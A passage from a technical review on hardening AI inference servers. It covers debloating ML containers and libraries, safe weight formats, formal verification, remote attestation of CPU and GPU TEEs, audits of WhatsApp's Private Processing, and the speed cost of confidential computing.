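In *Machine Learning Systems Are Bloated and Vulnerable*, Zhang, Ahmed and colleagues (2022) made the first broad measurement of bloat in machine learning containers. They took 15 TensorFlow and PyTorch containers and used each to train, adapt or serve a single model. They logged system calls to find which files each job opened, deleted the rest and ran the job again. Accuracy and speed stayed the same in the three containers they compared in detail.

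If a container shrinks from size *s* to *s′*, its bloat is (*s* − *s′*)/*s*. This ranged from 36% to 80%, and 13 of the 15 containers were more than half bloat. A vulnerability scanner had reported between 390 and 2,641 known flaws per container, and 66–99% of them were in the deleted files. Four of the containers served models:

| Container | Size before and after | Known flaws | Critical or high severity |
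|---|---|---|---|
| TorchServe, language model | 4.54 → 1.90 GB | 693 → 46 | 28 → 13 |
| TorchServe, image model | 4.49 → 1.94 GB | 692 → 33 | 28 → 12 |
| TensorFlow Serving, language model | 8.43 → 2.25 GB | 887 → 8 | 51 → 0 |
| TensorFlow Serving, image model | 8.43 → 3.92 GB | 887 → 8 | 51 → 0 |

These numbers overstate the gain in security. In the last container, 462 of the 887 flaws belonged to one package, `linux-libc-dev`, which holds header files for compiling C programs. Scanners attach the Linux kernel's flaws to this package because it is built from the kernel's source. But the package contains no runnable kernel, and a container uses the host's kernel anyway. Deleting it therefore reduces the number of flaws a scanner reports but does almost nothing to stop an attacker.

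Across all 15 containers, deletion removed about 76% of the reported flaws but only 21% of the critical ones (53 of 250, counting a flaw once for each container that has it). Most of the reported flaws were in small general-purpose packages that the jobs rarely opened. The machine-learning packages took up most of the space but had few reported flaws, and Zhang and colleagues wondered whether they were safer or whether fewer people had examined them. Zhao and colleagues' fuzzer found flaws in vLLM and SGLang within hours, which points to the second explanation.

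Deleting the files that no job opens can make vulnerability scans unreliable. Scanners identify a container's software from the lists that package managers leave behind, and the deletion removes those lists because no job opens them. A stripped container can therefore pass a scan while still containing vulnerabilities. Zhang and colleagues had to write their own check, which looked for the particular files behind each reported vulnerability.

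### Cutting inside the libraries

Deleting unused files can leave unused code behind, since a file stays whole if the job opens any part of it. Most of what remained in the stripped containers was shared libraries (files of compiled code that several programs can load), at 200 MB to 1.2 GB each. Zhang and Ali-Eldin (2025), in *The Hidden Bloat in Machine Learning Systems*, present Negativa-ML, a tool that removes unused code from inside these files. An earlier version removed unused CPU functions. The new version also removes unused GPU kernels, which are small programs that run on the GPU and are unrelated to the operating system's kernel.

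1. *Record.* The operator runs the workload once. Before the CPU can launch a GPU kernel for the first time, it has to call a driver function named `cuModuleGetFunction` with the kernel's name. Negativa-ML hooks this function and writes the names down. Because the call happens only once per kernel, recording slowed a test run by 41%, compared with 126% for NVIDIA's own profiler.
2. *Locate.* NVIDIA does not publish the layout of GPU code inside a library. But the compiler packs kernels into binary blocks called cubins, and an NVIDIA utility lists the kernels in each block and the block's position in the sequence. Negativa-ML uses that position to find the bytes the block occupies.
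3. *Select.* The tool keeps a block if it matches the machine's GPU architecture and contains at least one recorded kernel. GPU kernels can launch further kernels, which the hook doesn't see. The compiler puts those in the same block as the kernel that launches them, so keeping the whole block keeps them as well.
4. *Blank.* The tool overwrites everything else with zeros and arranges for the remaining code to load at its original memory addresses, so that references between functions still work.

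Zhang and Ali-Eldin removed unnecessary code from PyTorch, TensorFlow, vLLM and Hugging Face's Transformers, testing ten workloads and more than 300 libraries. Depending on the workload, 46% to 72% of the CPU code and 66% to 75% of the GPU code was unnecessary. The paper's headline figures are the highest in each range. For vLLM running Llama 2, their tool removed 68% of the CPU code, including 93% of about 873,000 functions, and 72% of the GPU code. The stripped libraries gave the same outputs as the originals. Removing the code took about 12 minutes for vLLM and cut about five seconds from a 43-second run, mainly in loading, so a server that starts once and runs for weeks gains little speed.

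More than 80% of the GPU blocks that the tool removed were for other GPU architectures. One PyTorch library contained code for six architectures. The machine's GPU can't load those blocks, so removing them saves disk space but barely changes the attack surface. An operator can get much of the same saving without profiling by compiling the engine for a single architecture, though this doesn't work for NVIDIA's closed-source libraries, which come already compiled. The CPU code matters more for security because it contains the parsers and the network functions.

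*MergeShuffle* (Zhang and Ali-Eldin, 2026) improves the last step. It takes a library and a list of byte ranges to keep, which can come from any profiling tool. It first overwrites everything outside those ranges with the byte `0xCC`, a trap instruction on x86 processors, so the program stops immediately if it jumps into removed code. Zeros would instead decode as a valid instruction that may write to memory. The tool then merges ranges separated by at most *g* bytes, because each separate range adds to the loading time. Merging uses some extra memory but doesn't restore any removed code, since the gaps already contain only traps.

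Finally, the tool moves the ranges closer together. Linux loads files in pages of *P* bytes, usually 4,096, so a range can only move by a multiple of *P*. If range *j* comes directly after range *i*, the wasted space between them is (start of *j* − end of *i*) mod *P*. Finding the order that wastes the least space is a version of the travelling salesman problem, which the tool solves approximately. The libraries for PyTorch inference shrank to about 40% of their original size, and a first run took about a third less time.

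### Whether unused code is dangerous

The case for debloating, or removing unneeded code, rests on flaws like Heartbleed, the 2014 bug in the encryption library OpenSSL. The *MergeShuffle* paper recounts that the bug was in an optional "heartbeat" feature that most users didn't need but that was included by default. Normal traffic rarely ran that code, but an attacker could trigger it. Copies of OpenSSL built without the feature were not vulnerable.

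An attacker's input can't reach most unused code, so flaws there are of no use to the attacker. For example, a chat request can't trigger a flaw in an image-segmentation routine that the server never calls. Counting the known flaws in deleted files doesn't show how many of them an attacker could have reached. Zhang and Ali-Eldin's 2025 study measured size, memory and speed, but not whether removing code stopped any attack.

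Unreachable code can still help an attacker who has already corrupted the program's memory, because they can jump to short fragments of existing code, called gadgets, and chain them into something useful. Counting gadgets before and after debloating is a common but poor measure of security in research, since an attacker needs only one chain that works. In an engine written in Python, an attacker may not need gadgets, because anyone who gets the interpreter to run their code can call anything the process is allowed to call.

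Removing code also risks removing something the server needs. The vLLM test used hand-entered input and a batch size of one. A busy server also handles long prompts, cancelled requests and full GPU memory, and any of these may call functions that a short profiling run did not record. Zhang and Ali-Eldin compared which parts of PyTorch's main GPU library five workloads used. For each pair of workloads, they divided the number of items both used by the number either used. The result was between 0.73 and 0.96 for CPU functions and between 0.06 and 0.42 for GPU kernels. A library that keeps only the GPU kernels one workload uses is therefore likely to fail on another, while the CPU functions kept for one workload cover much more of what another needs.

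### What removal tools get wrong

Most evaluations test a debloated program with the same kind of tests that guided the removal, so they miss problems those tests don't cover. *Revisiting Code Debloating with Ground Truth-based Evaluation* (Bilal, Zaffar and colleagues, 2026) uses a better standard, which is code marked by hand. Two researchers went through 11 programs and independently marked the code that a chosen feature needs, including its error handling. They agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement. They reduced one of the programs, the web server nginx, by 56% while keeping its ability to serve static files.

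Let *B* be the original code, *G* the part that the researchers marked as needed, and *D* the code that remains after a tool runs. The false removal rate is |*G* − *D*|/|*G*|, the share of needed code that the tool deleted. The false retention rate is |*D* − *G*|/|*B* − *G*|, the share of unneeded code that it kept. Each tool's averages below cover only the programs it could process. The first four rows count lines and the last three count functions, so the two groups are only roughly comparable.

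| Tool | How it decides | Needed code removed | Unneeded code kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blade | deletes code and sees if tests still pass | 71% | 9% |
| Chisel | deletes code and sees if tests still pass | 73% | 10% |
| Cov | keeps what the tests execute | 55% | 24% |
| Cov_A | as Cov, plus related code | 29% | 57% |
| LMCAS | analyses the code without test cases | 5% | 85% |
| Trimmer | analyses the code without test cases | 6% | 66% |
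| Occam | analyses the code without test cases | 0% | 80% |

No tool did well at both keeping needed code and removing unneeded code. On nginx, Blade removed 31% of the needed lines, Chisel did not finish within the time limit, and Cov's output produced 1,489 compiler errors. Occam removed nothing that nginx needed, but kept 99% of the unneeded functions.

Some of the mistakes created new vulnerabilities. Blade removed the locks from a multithreaded sorting program, and the tests still passed because the resulting faults appear only with unlucky timing. Several tools deleted `uniq`'s code for rejecting bad input, and the program then went into an endless loop. While working on the file-deletion command `rm`, Blade removed a check that stops it from following certain directory entries. Running the tests on the result deleted the `/bin` directory in Blade's own container.

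These were small C programs, so the error rates don't carry over directly to inference engines, but some of the kinds of mistake do. Negativa-ML keeps whatever ran during profiling, so it should not remove a lock that the profiled workload used, as Blade did. It also cuts whole functions rather than single lines, so it can't leave half of an if-else statement behind. But it can't distinguish an error handler that never ran from bloat. Bilal and colleagues point out that more tests don't fully solve this, because some handlers run only when the system itself fails, for instance when a disk is full.

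An earlier comparison by Brown and colleagues tested ten code-removal tools on twenty programs. Only 22% of attempts on the most complex programs succeeded, and 13% produced sound results. PyTorch and vLLM are far more complex than any program in these tests. For a production engine, it is safer to remove whole packages, whole files and code for other GPUs, and to treat a fine-grained tool's output as a list of features that developers might leave out of the next build.

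### Building small from the start

An operator can start with an empty container image, such as Docker's `scratch`, instead of removing files from a large one. The developer compiles the server in a separate container that has the compilers and tools, then copies only the finished program and the libraries it needs into the empty image. Someone still has to decide what to include, but a forgotten file usually causes an error when the program starts rather than a hidden fault months later.

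How much code can be removed depends on the engine. llama.cpp is a compiled program with few dependencies, so it suits this approach well. vLLM needs a Python interpreter, PyTorch and hundreds of megabytes of other packages. It also uses Triton, which calls a C compiler when it compiles GPU kernels while the server is running. vLLM breaks without that compiler, but an intruder could easily use it too.

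*Numbat* (2026) describes a machine-learning framework whose newer GPU path compiles all GPU kernels in advance to SPIR-V, a standard format for GPU programs, and embeds them in the library. The machine then needs only a display driver, with no NVIDIA toolkit or separate compiler. The driver still compiles SPIR-V into the GPU's own instructions, but every GPU server needs a driver anyway.

Leaving out the shell helps because many attacks depend on it. Command injection, one of the most common flaws in Shifat and colleagues' survey, often fails if there is no shell to interpret the injected text. The benefit is smaller in a Python container because the interpreter can do everything a shell can.

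A debugger can read the weights and prompts in a running engine's memory. Removing it from the image helps only if nobody can add one later. On Kubernetes, an administrator can attach a temporary container with debugging tools to a running one, so the operator has to withdraw that permission too. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list the absence of breakpoints, traces and counters among the properties of a trusted execution environment (TEE), which enforces this in hardware. Without debugging access, the operator's own engineers can't inspect the running engine when something goes wrong, so they have to plan in advance which error reports the server may write.

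The engine's optional features can be removed next. An internal text service doesn't need image decoding, add-on weights, tool-call parsing or a cache shared between machines. Turning a feature off in the settings blocks requests to it, but the code stays in the process, and anyone who can change the settings can turn it on again. Compiling the feature out is safer, but few Python engines make that easy because their features share modules and import one another at startup.

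Keeping secrets out of the program also helps. A generic loader can run any model of the types it supports but contains no weights or keys. It fetches the encrypted weights at startup, and a key service releases the key only to approved software. Outsiders can then inspect the loader without learning anything about the model, and a thief who steals the container image gets neither the weights nor the key.

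Pattern Labs and Anthropic say that an owner may want to hide a model's architecture, meaning the order and layout of its operations. A loader can read the architecture from an encrypted configuration file if the model uses familiar building blocks. A new type of layer usually needs new code, and the owner must then either publish that code or keep part of the engine closed to inspection.

### Weight files that hold only data

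Pickle can run code during decoding because a pickle file is a list of instructions for a small virtual machine, some of which look up a Python function by name and call it. PyTorch has restricted its loader to a list of permitted types, but in 2025 its maintainers disclosed a flaw, CVE-2025-32434, that let a malicious file run code anyway.

The safetensors format, from the company Hugging Face, contains no executable instructions, which is much better protection than filtering a format that allows them. The first eight bytes of a file give the length of a header, which lists the name, number type, shape and position of each block of weights. The rest of the file is the weights. The loader checks that the positions lie within the file, don't overlap and fit the stated shapes.

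Safetensors does not detect altered weights. A tampered file with a valid header loads normally, so the operator also has to compare its hash with a known value. Any format also needs a parser, and one written in C can write past the end of its memory if it doesn't check the lengths given in the file. Some models also come with Python code, and most come with a chat template, which is itself a short program in a template language. An operator who has only a pickle file can convert it once, in a sandbox without network access, and serve the converted copy.

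### Smaller operating systems

The same reasoning applies to the operating system beneath the container. A general-purpose Linux installation includes package managers, login services, scripting languages and drivers for hardware the server doesn't have. Talos Linux, an operating system made for Kubernetes, has no shell or SSH login, and administrators control it through an API. Apple's Private Cloud Compute also has no remote shell. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest that cloud providers not install their own control programs inside customers' virtual machines, which removes both code and a way for the provider's staff to get in.

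The Linux kernel is large, but an operator can compile it without the file systems, network protocols and drivers that the server doesn't use. A microkernel is smaller still because it handles only memory, scheduling and messages between processes. The microkernel seL4, for example, has roughly 10,000 lines of code. Drivers and file systems run as ordinary programs, so a flaw in one doesn't give an attacker control of the whole system.

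NVIDIA's GPU driver doesn't run on seL4, so a practical design would put Linux and the driver in a virtual machine on top of the microkernel. The weights and prompts, which are most of what an attacker wants from an inference server, would still be inside that Linux system when the GPU used them, and would depend on the Linux kernel and the driver for protection. The microkernel could protect other parts, such as a small process that holds the encryption keys, if an attacker broke into the virtual machine.

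### Proving what the remaining code does

Formal verification means proving that a program has a stated property for every possible input, with a proof that a computer checks. Until recently it took so much work that it was practical only for small, important programs. The proof that seL4 matches its specification took about 20 person-years for fewer than 10,000 lines of C. An engine with hundreds of thousands of functions was far too large to verify, which was one of the best arguments for keeping code small.

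AI has reduced the human work needed to prove security properties of code. Smith (2026) reports in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* that Anthropic and the company Theorem used the model Claude to prove such properties for the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, with an average of almost 1.5 million lines of proof per library. A proof checker checks the proofs, so people only have to read the statement of what each proof establishes and its assumptions. These are much shorter and clearer for a program that does one thing and makes few system calls.

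Some of the new proofs apply to compiled programs instead of source code. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents what the security firm Zellic believes is the first published proof of this kind to cover a Linux process from start to finish as it runs an ordinary x86 program, including its C library. A proof about the binary holds even if the compiler has bugs. It also suits remote attestation, which identifies binaries rather than source code.

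TensorLean, a tool from Columbia University and the security company CertiK, extends formal verification to GPU code. It works on PTX, the low-level language into which NVIDIA's compiler translates GPU kernels. *A Team of Researchers from Columbia and CertiK Introduce TensorLean* (Sutter, 2026) reports that the tool proved 83 of 149 kernel instances correct and exposed 38 bugs. Ordinary testing of GPU kernels evidently misses many bugs.

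*Provably Safe and Fast GPU Kernels in Rust* (Pasham, 2026) presents an early preview of a tool that proves that a GPU kernel never reads or writes outside its memory, that its threads don't interfere with one another's shared data, and that all threads reach the points where they must wait for each other. The tool doesn't prove that the kernel computes the right result, so a kernel that subtracts where it should add would still pass. The compiled kernel needs no safety checks while it runs, so the guarantee doesn't slow it down. Pasham warns that the preview probably has soundness gaps.

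A proof about a complete inference service has to cover how the program handles users' data. Many AI providers promise zero data retention (ZDR), meaning they won't keep customers' prompts and answers. In November 2026 the security firm Dragos reported evidence of privacy failures at several of them, and OpenRouter, which passes requests to many providers, withdrew 125 inference endpoints from its zero-retention list. *Formally Verified ZDR AI Inference* (Kang, December 2026) proposes replacing the promise with a proof about the software inside a TEE, and presents two designs.

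Verity is a service written to be verified, and runs the small model Qwen3-0.6B. Its proofs establish that a successful response depends only on the current request and the approved model, and that it returns through the requesting client's encrypted channel. They also cover how the service starts worker processes and reuses private memory. These guarantees go beyond memory safety. In Kang's example, an engine reads KV-cache entries left over from Alice's medical records while answering Bob. Every memory access is valid, but Bob's answer depends on Alice's data. Zhao and colleagues' fuzzer found this kind of contamination in widely used engines.

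Bastion uses an existing program, llama2.c, without modifying it. It proves that the compiled program can't create, change or delete files, and can write output only to one private pipe, a channel to another process. The proof holds for any weights in the Llama-2-7B layout, so the operator can update the model without a new proof. The proof does not cover whether the answers are correct or what the process at the other end of the pipe does with them.

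Both designs assume that the TEE's hardware keeps memory private and accurately reports which software is running, and that the client checks this report before sending any data. Their proofs, like all proofs about programs, also assume that the processor and operating system behave as modeled. Even if the proofs are correct, data could still leak in ways the model doesn't cover, such as through timing.

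Proofs of this kind add no work at run time because the checking happens before deployment. The slowdown comes from the choice of engine. llama2.c is a few hundred lines of C that run on a CPU and handle one request at a time, without the batching and GPU kernels that make vLLM fast. Qwen3-0.6B has 0.6 billion parameters, about 1/200 as many as the model on Senges's server. A busy service moved to either design today would lose most of its speed or the quality of its answers.

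The company could use the same method on the small processes around the engine. For example, if it rewrote a split server's output parser as a small compiled program, a proof like Bastion's could show that the parser writes only to one pipe.

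## Remote attestation of the loaded software

A proof about a program protects users only if the server is running that program. A dishonest operator could publish the verified code and run something else, and users can't look inside the machine to find out. Remote attestation, a hardware-signed statement of what the machine loaded, lets users check before they send a prompt and the model owner check before releasing the key to the weights. It doesn't reveal changes an attacker later makes in memory.

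### Building the record

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short value, which is 48 bytes long for SHA-384. Changing a single bit of the file produces a completely different value, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash.

A server could keep its hashes in an ordinary list, but malicious software could then edit the list. The processor therefore provides registers that software can add to but never set. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Implement Kubernetes Pod-Level Remote Attestation for Confidential Workloads on dstack*, give the rule for Intel TDX, Intel's technology for confidential virtual machines:

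new = H(old || measurement)

H is the hash function, and || joins two values end to end. Because the old value goes into the new one, the final value depends on every component and their order.

As a toy example, suppose the measurements are 17 for the bootloader, 42 for the kernel and 88 for the container image. The register starts at 0, and H(old || measurement) is the last three digits of 31 × old + measurement.

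| What the machine loads | Register after each step |
|---|---|
| bootloader (17), kernel (42), container (88) | 17 → 569 → **727** |
| bootloader (17), altered kernel (43), container (88) | 17 → 570 → **758** |
| bootloader (17), container (88), kernel (42) | 17 → 615 → **107** |

An attacker could easily find a later measurement that brings the register back to 727 under this toy rule, but doing the same with SHA-384 is infeasible. The bootloader records the kernel before starting it, so an altered kernel can add entries once it is running but can't remove its own.

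The verifier cannot recover the individual measurements from the final value, so the server also sends an event log that lists them. The verifier applies the rule to each entry in order and accepts the log only if the result matches the signed register value. The log needs no protection, because any edit would change the result.

### The chain from firmware to weights

Each stage of startup measures the next one before handing over control. *RFC 9334*, the Internet Engineering Task Force's guide to attestation, gives the example of a BIOS in read-only memory that measures a bootloader, which then measures the kernel. Nothing measures the first stage, so it has to be hardware or code that an attacker can't change.

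On Intel TDX, the processor hashes the virtual machine's firmware when it creates the machine, and that hash stays fixed for the machine's lifetime. In the system that Yang and colleagues built, the next measurement covers a single file that contains the kernel, its startup files, its boot settings and one hash for the entire file system. The build process computes the file system's hash by hashing every block of the disk, then hashing groups of those hashes, and so on until a single root hash remains. The kernel checks each block against this tree of hashes as it reads the block, so the server can start without first hashing the whole disk.

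Meta's white paper *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025, last revised October 2026) describes an attestation chain that extends to the model. The service, which summarises private messages and helps users write them, runs on AMD processors with SEV-SNP, AMD's counterpart to TDX.

1. The processor computes a launch digest over the firmware, the kernel, the kernel's settings and the startup files.
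2. The startup files contain the expected hash of the main file system and check it.
3. The main file system contains a package loader and a list of expected hashes.
4. The package loader checks the application's container image, the model, the system prompts and a cache of compiled GPU kernels before the service uses them.

The weights belong in the chain because an operator who measured only the code could run the approved engine with a different model.

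The measurement should cover configuration too. *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), by the security firm Trail of Bits, reports 28 problems found before the service launched, eight of them severe. In one, the system read environment variables from a file after taking the measurement, so a malicious insider at Meta could have set a variable that makes Linux load an extra library, and the attestation would still have passed. In another, the measurement left out the tables that describe the machine's hardware to the kernel. The host supplies those tables, so it could have described a fake device and got the kernel to give it access to protected memory.

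NCC Group (2025) audited the same service and found that the host could have attached network interfaces through which private data might leave. Meta has since restricted the variables, added a check on the hardware tables and removed network interfaces from the virtual machine. None of these problems involved breaking the cryptography or the chip.

### Secure boot and measured boot

Secure boot starts each stage only if its signature is valid, whereas measured boot records each stage's hash and starts it regardless.

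Secure boot blocks unapproved code even when nobody is monitoring the machine, but it usually accepts anything the key holder has ever signed, including old releases with known flaws. Measured boot does not block code by itself, but it identifies the exact version loaded. Each remote party, such as a user or a model owner, can then apply its own standard to decide whether that version is acceptable.

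Most confidential systems both restrict which software can load and measure what does load. According to Meta, NVIDIA's GPUs run only firmware that NVIDIA has signed, and also measure it for later attestation. Similarly, the startup files in Meta's virtual machine reject a file system with the wrong hash, and the launch digest covers the code that does this check. A client that recognises the launch digest therefore knows that the file system is checked, even though the processor never measures it.

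### The exchange

Birkholz and colleagues name three roles. The attester is the machine under examination, the verifier judges its evidence, and the relying party acts on the result. One program can play more than one role. A typical exchange goes like this:

1. The verifier sends a nonce, a random number that it uses only once.
2. The server creates a pair of keys inside the trusted execution environment (TEE). The private key never leaves it. The server computes *d* = H(nonce || public key).
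3. The server asks the hardware for a report that contains the measurements and *d*, and the hardware signs it. TDX reserves a 64-byte field for data such as *d*.
4. The verifier follows the signature's certificates up to the chip maker and checks that none has been revoked. It compares the measurements with reference values, confirms that debugging is off, and computes *d* again for itself.
5. If everything matches, the relying party uses the public key to set up an encrypted session that only this TEE can read.

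A user completes this exchange before sending a prompt, and the model owner's key server completes it before releasing the key that decrypts the weights. Birkholz and colleagues list this second use among their examples. The weights can then be stored encrypted on a disk that the infrastructure provider controls. Pattern Labs and Anthropic explain that a cloud key service can be set to decrypt only for an attested TEE, or the TEE can generate the key itself.

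An insider with the cloud account's administrator login could still edit such a rule. *ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov et al., 2026) therefore runs the key server in its own TEE. The owner attests the key server before giving it the rules. This moves control of the rules out of the cloud account, but someone still has to approve updates to the key server.

The server can request the key before its operating system has finished starting. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) describes a network that runs confidential virtual machines on untrusted hardware, where a small agent in the startup files carries out the attestation at this stage. The key comes back encrypted so that only that virtual machine can decrypt it, which prevents the computers that relay the messages from using it.

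Designs also differ in who checks the hardware's signature. WhatsApp contains AMD's root key and checks the whole certificate chain on the phone. In *OpenPcc* (2026), an open-source inference service built on TDX and NVIDIA GPUs, Intel's online service checks the evidence and issues a signed token, which the client then checks. This makes the client simpler, but it has to trust Intel's service as well as Intel's chip, and it can't start a new session when the service is down.

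### What goes wrong when a part is missing

Without a nonce, a client can't tell an old attestation report from a new one. Trail of Bits found this flaw in WhatsApp's service. An attacker who broke into one TEE once could have saved its report and encryption keys, set up a fake server anywhere, and presented the saved report to every user who connected. Meta now includes a random value from the client's connection request in each report.

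*OpenPcc* uses a nonce from Intel's service and lets a gateway reuse a token for up to five minutes. It argues that this limits replay to a few minutes. The limit applies to a stolen token but not to a stolen private key, because the server keeps the same key pair for as long as it runs. An attacker who extracted the private key could wait for each new token and keep impersonating the server until its next restart. Meta's server creates a new key pair for each connection, which is safer and adds little overhead because generating a key is fast.

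If the report doesn't include the server's public key, the client can't tell whose key it has received. An attacker in the middle of the connection can pass along a genuine report and replace the key with their own. The client then encrypts the prompt with the attacker's key. The operator could vouch for the server's key with an ordinary web certificate, but then the user would have to trust the operator, whom the attestation was supposed to check.

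A nonce and a bound key don't prevent a server from running an old image that passed review before a serious flaw was discovered, because its report would still be fresh, correctly signed and accurate. According to heise online's *Writing Help*, WhatsApp's service was criticised in both audits for not checking for outdated images. Without this check, an attacker could have kept using a vulnerable version indefinitely.

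Meta's current design gives every approved file an expiry date. Virtual machine images last for weeks, and models for months. For emergencies, Meta publishes a revocation list every three hours, with a signature that is valid for a day. Because the host delivers the list to the virtual machine, a malicious host could hold back a new one and keep a revoked image in use for up to about 24 hours. Expiry also depends on an accurate clock, which the host would normally control. Meta's virtual machines instead get the time from an authenticated network source and then count forward with a timer that the host can't influence.

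The chip's own firmware can be out of date too. WhatsApp's client used to read the firmware's patch level from the attestation report, but an attacker who had taken over vulnerable firmware could have falsified it. The client now reads the patch level from AMD's certificate for the chip's signing key. AMD derives that key from a secret in the chip and the versions of its firmware, and the certificate lists those versions. The client compares the patch level with a minimum built into the app, so people who don't update WhatsApp keep the old minimum.

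*OpenPcc*'s client is more lenient and accepts platforms that Intel's service marks "OutOfDate", meaning they lack security fixes that Intel has released. That may be convenient for a prototype, but anyone who deploys the code should remove the exception.

Trail of Bits also found that WhatsApp accepted reports from any genuine AMD chip with the right features. An attacker who had compromised one chip, for example through physical access, could have used that chip to pose as Meta's data centre. Meta now publishes the identities of the chips it has authorised.

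### Attestation identifies code

Attestation identifies the code that a machine loaded but does not show that the code is safe (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *The Proxy Knows Too Much*). The vulnerable LMCache server would have passed every check described so far, and so would an engine deliberately written to log prompts.

A measurement becomes useful once somebody has read the source code, rebuilt it and obtained the same hash. This is more practical when there is less code. Xie and colleagues built a gateway that handles plain text only inside a TEE, and its trusted part has 851 lines. They planted ten violations of its security rules and gave the code to two AI coding agents. One found eight and the other found all ten. Auditing an engine like vLLM, with its hundreds of thousands of library functions, is a much larger job. This is one more reason to remove unneeded code and put only the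 necessary parts inside the TEE.

### Checking the processor and the GPU together

The processor's report doesn't cover the GPU, which holds the weights and the KV cache most of the time. A GPU's report isn't enough either. Intel (2026) describes a GPU on its own as an incomplete TEE, because a confidential virtual machine on the CPU has to establish trust in the GPU and control what is sent to it. A genuine GPU attached to an ordinary server would receive its data from memory that the server's administrator can read.

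Schambach and colleagues explain the GPU's half of the attestation. Software in the virtual machine sends the GPU a nonce. The GPU returns a report on its firmware and configuration, signed with a key derived at startup. A second key, built into the chip, certifies the first. The verifier traces the certificate chain back to NVIDIA and checks with an NVIDIA service whether any certificate has been revoked. It then downloads the reference values for the driver and firmware versions in the report, and every measurement must match them.

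To connect the two reports, Intel's service checks the TDX report itself, sends the GPU evidence to NVIDIA's service, and issues one token that covers both. A single request can include up to eight GPUs. If NVIDIA's service doesn't respond, Intel issues no token. Operators can run the GPU verifier locally, but it still needs reference values and certificate status from NVIDIA.

The *Decentralized Compute* paper instead puts the GPU's report into the free field of the TDX report, so the processor's signature covers both. *C8s* (2026), a design for confidential Kubernetes clusters, also bases trust on the CPU and includes the GPU's evidence in a combined report for each machine. Meta's virtual machine checks the GPU at startup and shuts down if the check fails. The user's phone does not need to check the GPU's report, because the launch digest covers the software that checks it.

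Once the checks succeed, the GPU and the driver in the virtual machine agree on session keys. They use AES-GCM to encrypt the data that passes between them and to detect tampering. Because the GPU can't read the virtual machine's private memory, the driver places the encrypted data in a "bounce buffer", unprotected memory that both can access.

Sources disagree about whether data stays encrypted inside the GPU. *OpenPcc* and *C8s* describe GPU memory as encrypted. Meta lists unencrypted GPU memory as a known weakness of the H100, along with unencrypted NVLink, the fast connection between GPUs. Meta's account is more credible because Meta is admitting a gap in its own product. On the H100, access controls and the difficulty of tapping the chip's package protect the memory. NVIDIA's newer Blackwell GPUs encrypt NVLink.

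### Attesting one pod

Kubernetes runs containers in groups called pods, and several pods usually share a machine. A report on the whole machine identifies its operating system but not necessarily the pod that will receive a prompt.

Confidential Containers, an open-source project, gives every pod its own confidential virtual machine. Yang and colleagues measured about 2 GB of memory overhead per pod, so a 64 GB host had room for about 30 pods. They also argue that the project attests the guest operating system but not the container image. They are promoting a competing design, dstack-capsule, in which many pods share one virtual machine.

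The obvious way to attest a shared machine would be to add each pod's hash to a register. But pods come and go all day and the register can't forget any of them, so a verifier would need the full history of the machine to make sense of the value. Yang and colleagues split the information instead:

1. While the machine starts, the register records a small agent program's configuration and public key.
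2. When setup is complete, the agent permanently stops accepting privileged pods and adds nothing more to the register.
3. When a pod asks for a report, the agent finds out from the kernel which pod is asking, and ignores any identity that the pod claims for itself.
4. The agent hashes the pod's identity and specification together with data from the caller, and puts the result in the free field of the TDX report.

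The verifier uses the registers to check the machine and the free field to check the pod. In a test, a pod that claimed another pod's identity received a report containing its own identity. The register's value did not change while 20 pods started. Each idle pod added about 2 MB, and producing a report took about 24 milliseconds. The timings call for some caution because the paper lists the test hardware as Ice Lake processors, which predate TDX.

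If the specification names a container image by a movable label such as "latest", the image can change while the hash of the specification stays the same, so operators need to name each image by its own hash. Pods in this design also share a kernel, so an attacker who escapes from one may reach the others. The design doesn't yet cover GPUs, so most inference engines can't use it.

Schambach and colleagues point out that a Kubernetes administrator can normally open a command line inside a confidential virtual machine and read what is there. Their system therefore attests the application separately. A module in the guest's kernel hashes the application and signs the result, and the key server gives secrets only to an application that passes. They also turn off memory dumps. The system still relies on the guest's kernel, because the tested version doesn't encrypt the application's memory separately.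 Yang and colleagues take the simpler approach of blocking the command line unless a pod opts in.

### What it costs in speed

Published measurements of the slowdown range from about 1% to more than 60%. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) of the company Confidential.ai ran the same workloads with confidential mode on and off on one machine with eight B200 GPUs. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* reports the company's own test on the B300. All the tests below used Intel TDX, and the last column gives the reported effect on output rate.

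| Test | GPU and engine | Model and workload | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid | 4 or 8 B200s, patched SGLang | MiniMax-M2.7 (229 billion parameters), 1,024 tokens in, 2,048 out, 32 requests at once | 1.5% on 4 GPUs, about 3% on 8 |
| Asad and Grunseid | 1 B200, SGLang as released | Qwen3-8B, 16 to 64 requests at once | 34–39% |
| NVIDIA | B300, SGLang with recent changes | Qwen3.5-397B, 1,024 or 8,192 tokens in, 1,024 out, 4 to 256 requests at once | 1.0–7.5% |
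| Schambach and colleagues | 1 H200, TensorRT-LLM | Llama-3.1-8B, 128 tokens in, 128 out, batches of 1 to 64 | 62.8% down to 35.0% |
| *OpenPcc* | 1 H100, vLLM | Llama-3 8B, 32 to 1,024 tokens in, 128 out, batches of up to 64 | median 3.78% |

Asad and Grunseid's explanation accounts for much of the spread. The GPU computes about as fast in confidential mode, but communicating with it takes longer. Each command from the CPU takes about 12 microseconds longer, so the extra time per step is roughly the number of commands times 12 microseconds. vLLM sent about 185 commands for each step of a 9-billion-parameter model, so the predicted extra time was 2.2 milliseconds, and the measured time was 2.28. Output fell by a third, from 1,772 to 1,179 tokens per second.

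An engine can avoid most of this by recording a whole step as a CUDA graph, which the CPU starts with a single command. In a synthetic test, this reduced the time per step from 2.41 to 1.04 times normal.

SGLang normally copies each new token back to the CPU while the GPU begins the next step, but confidential mode made the GPU wait for the copy. Moving the copy to a separate thread reduced the slowdown for a 72-billion-parameter model on one GPU to a median of 1.2% across ten workloads, with a worst case of 6.5%.

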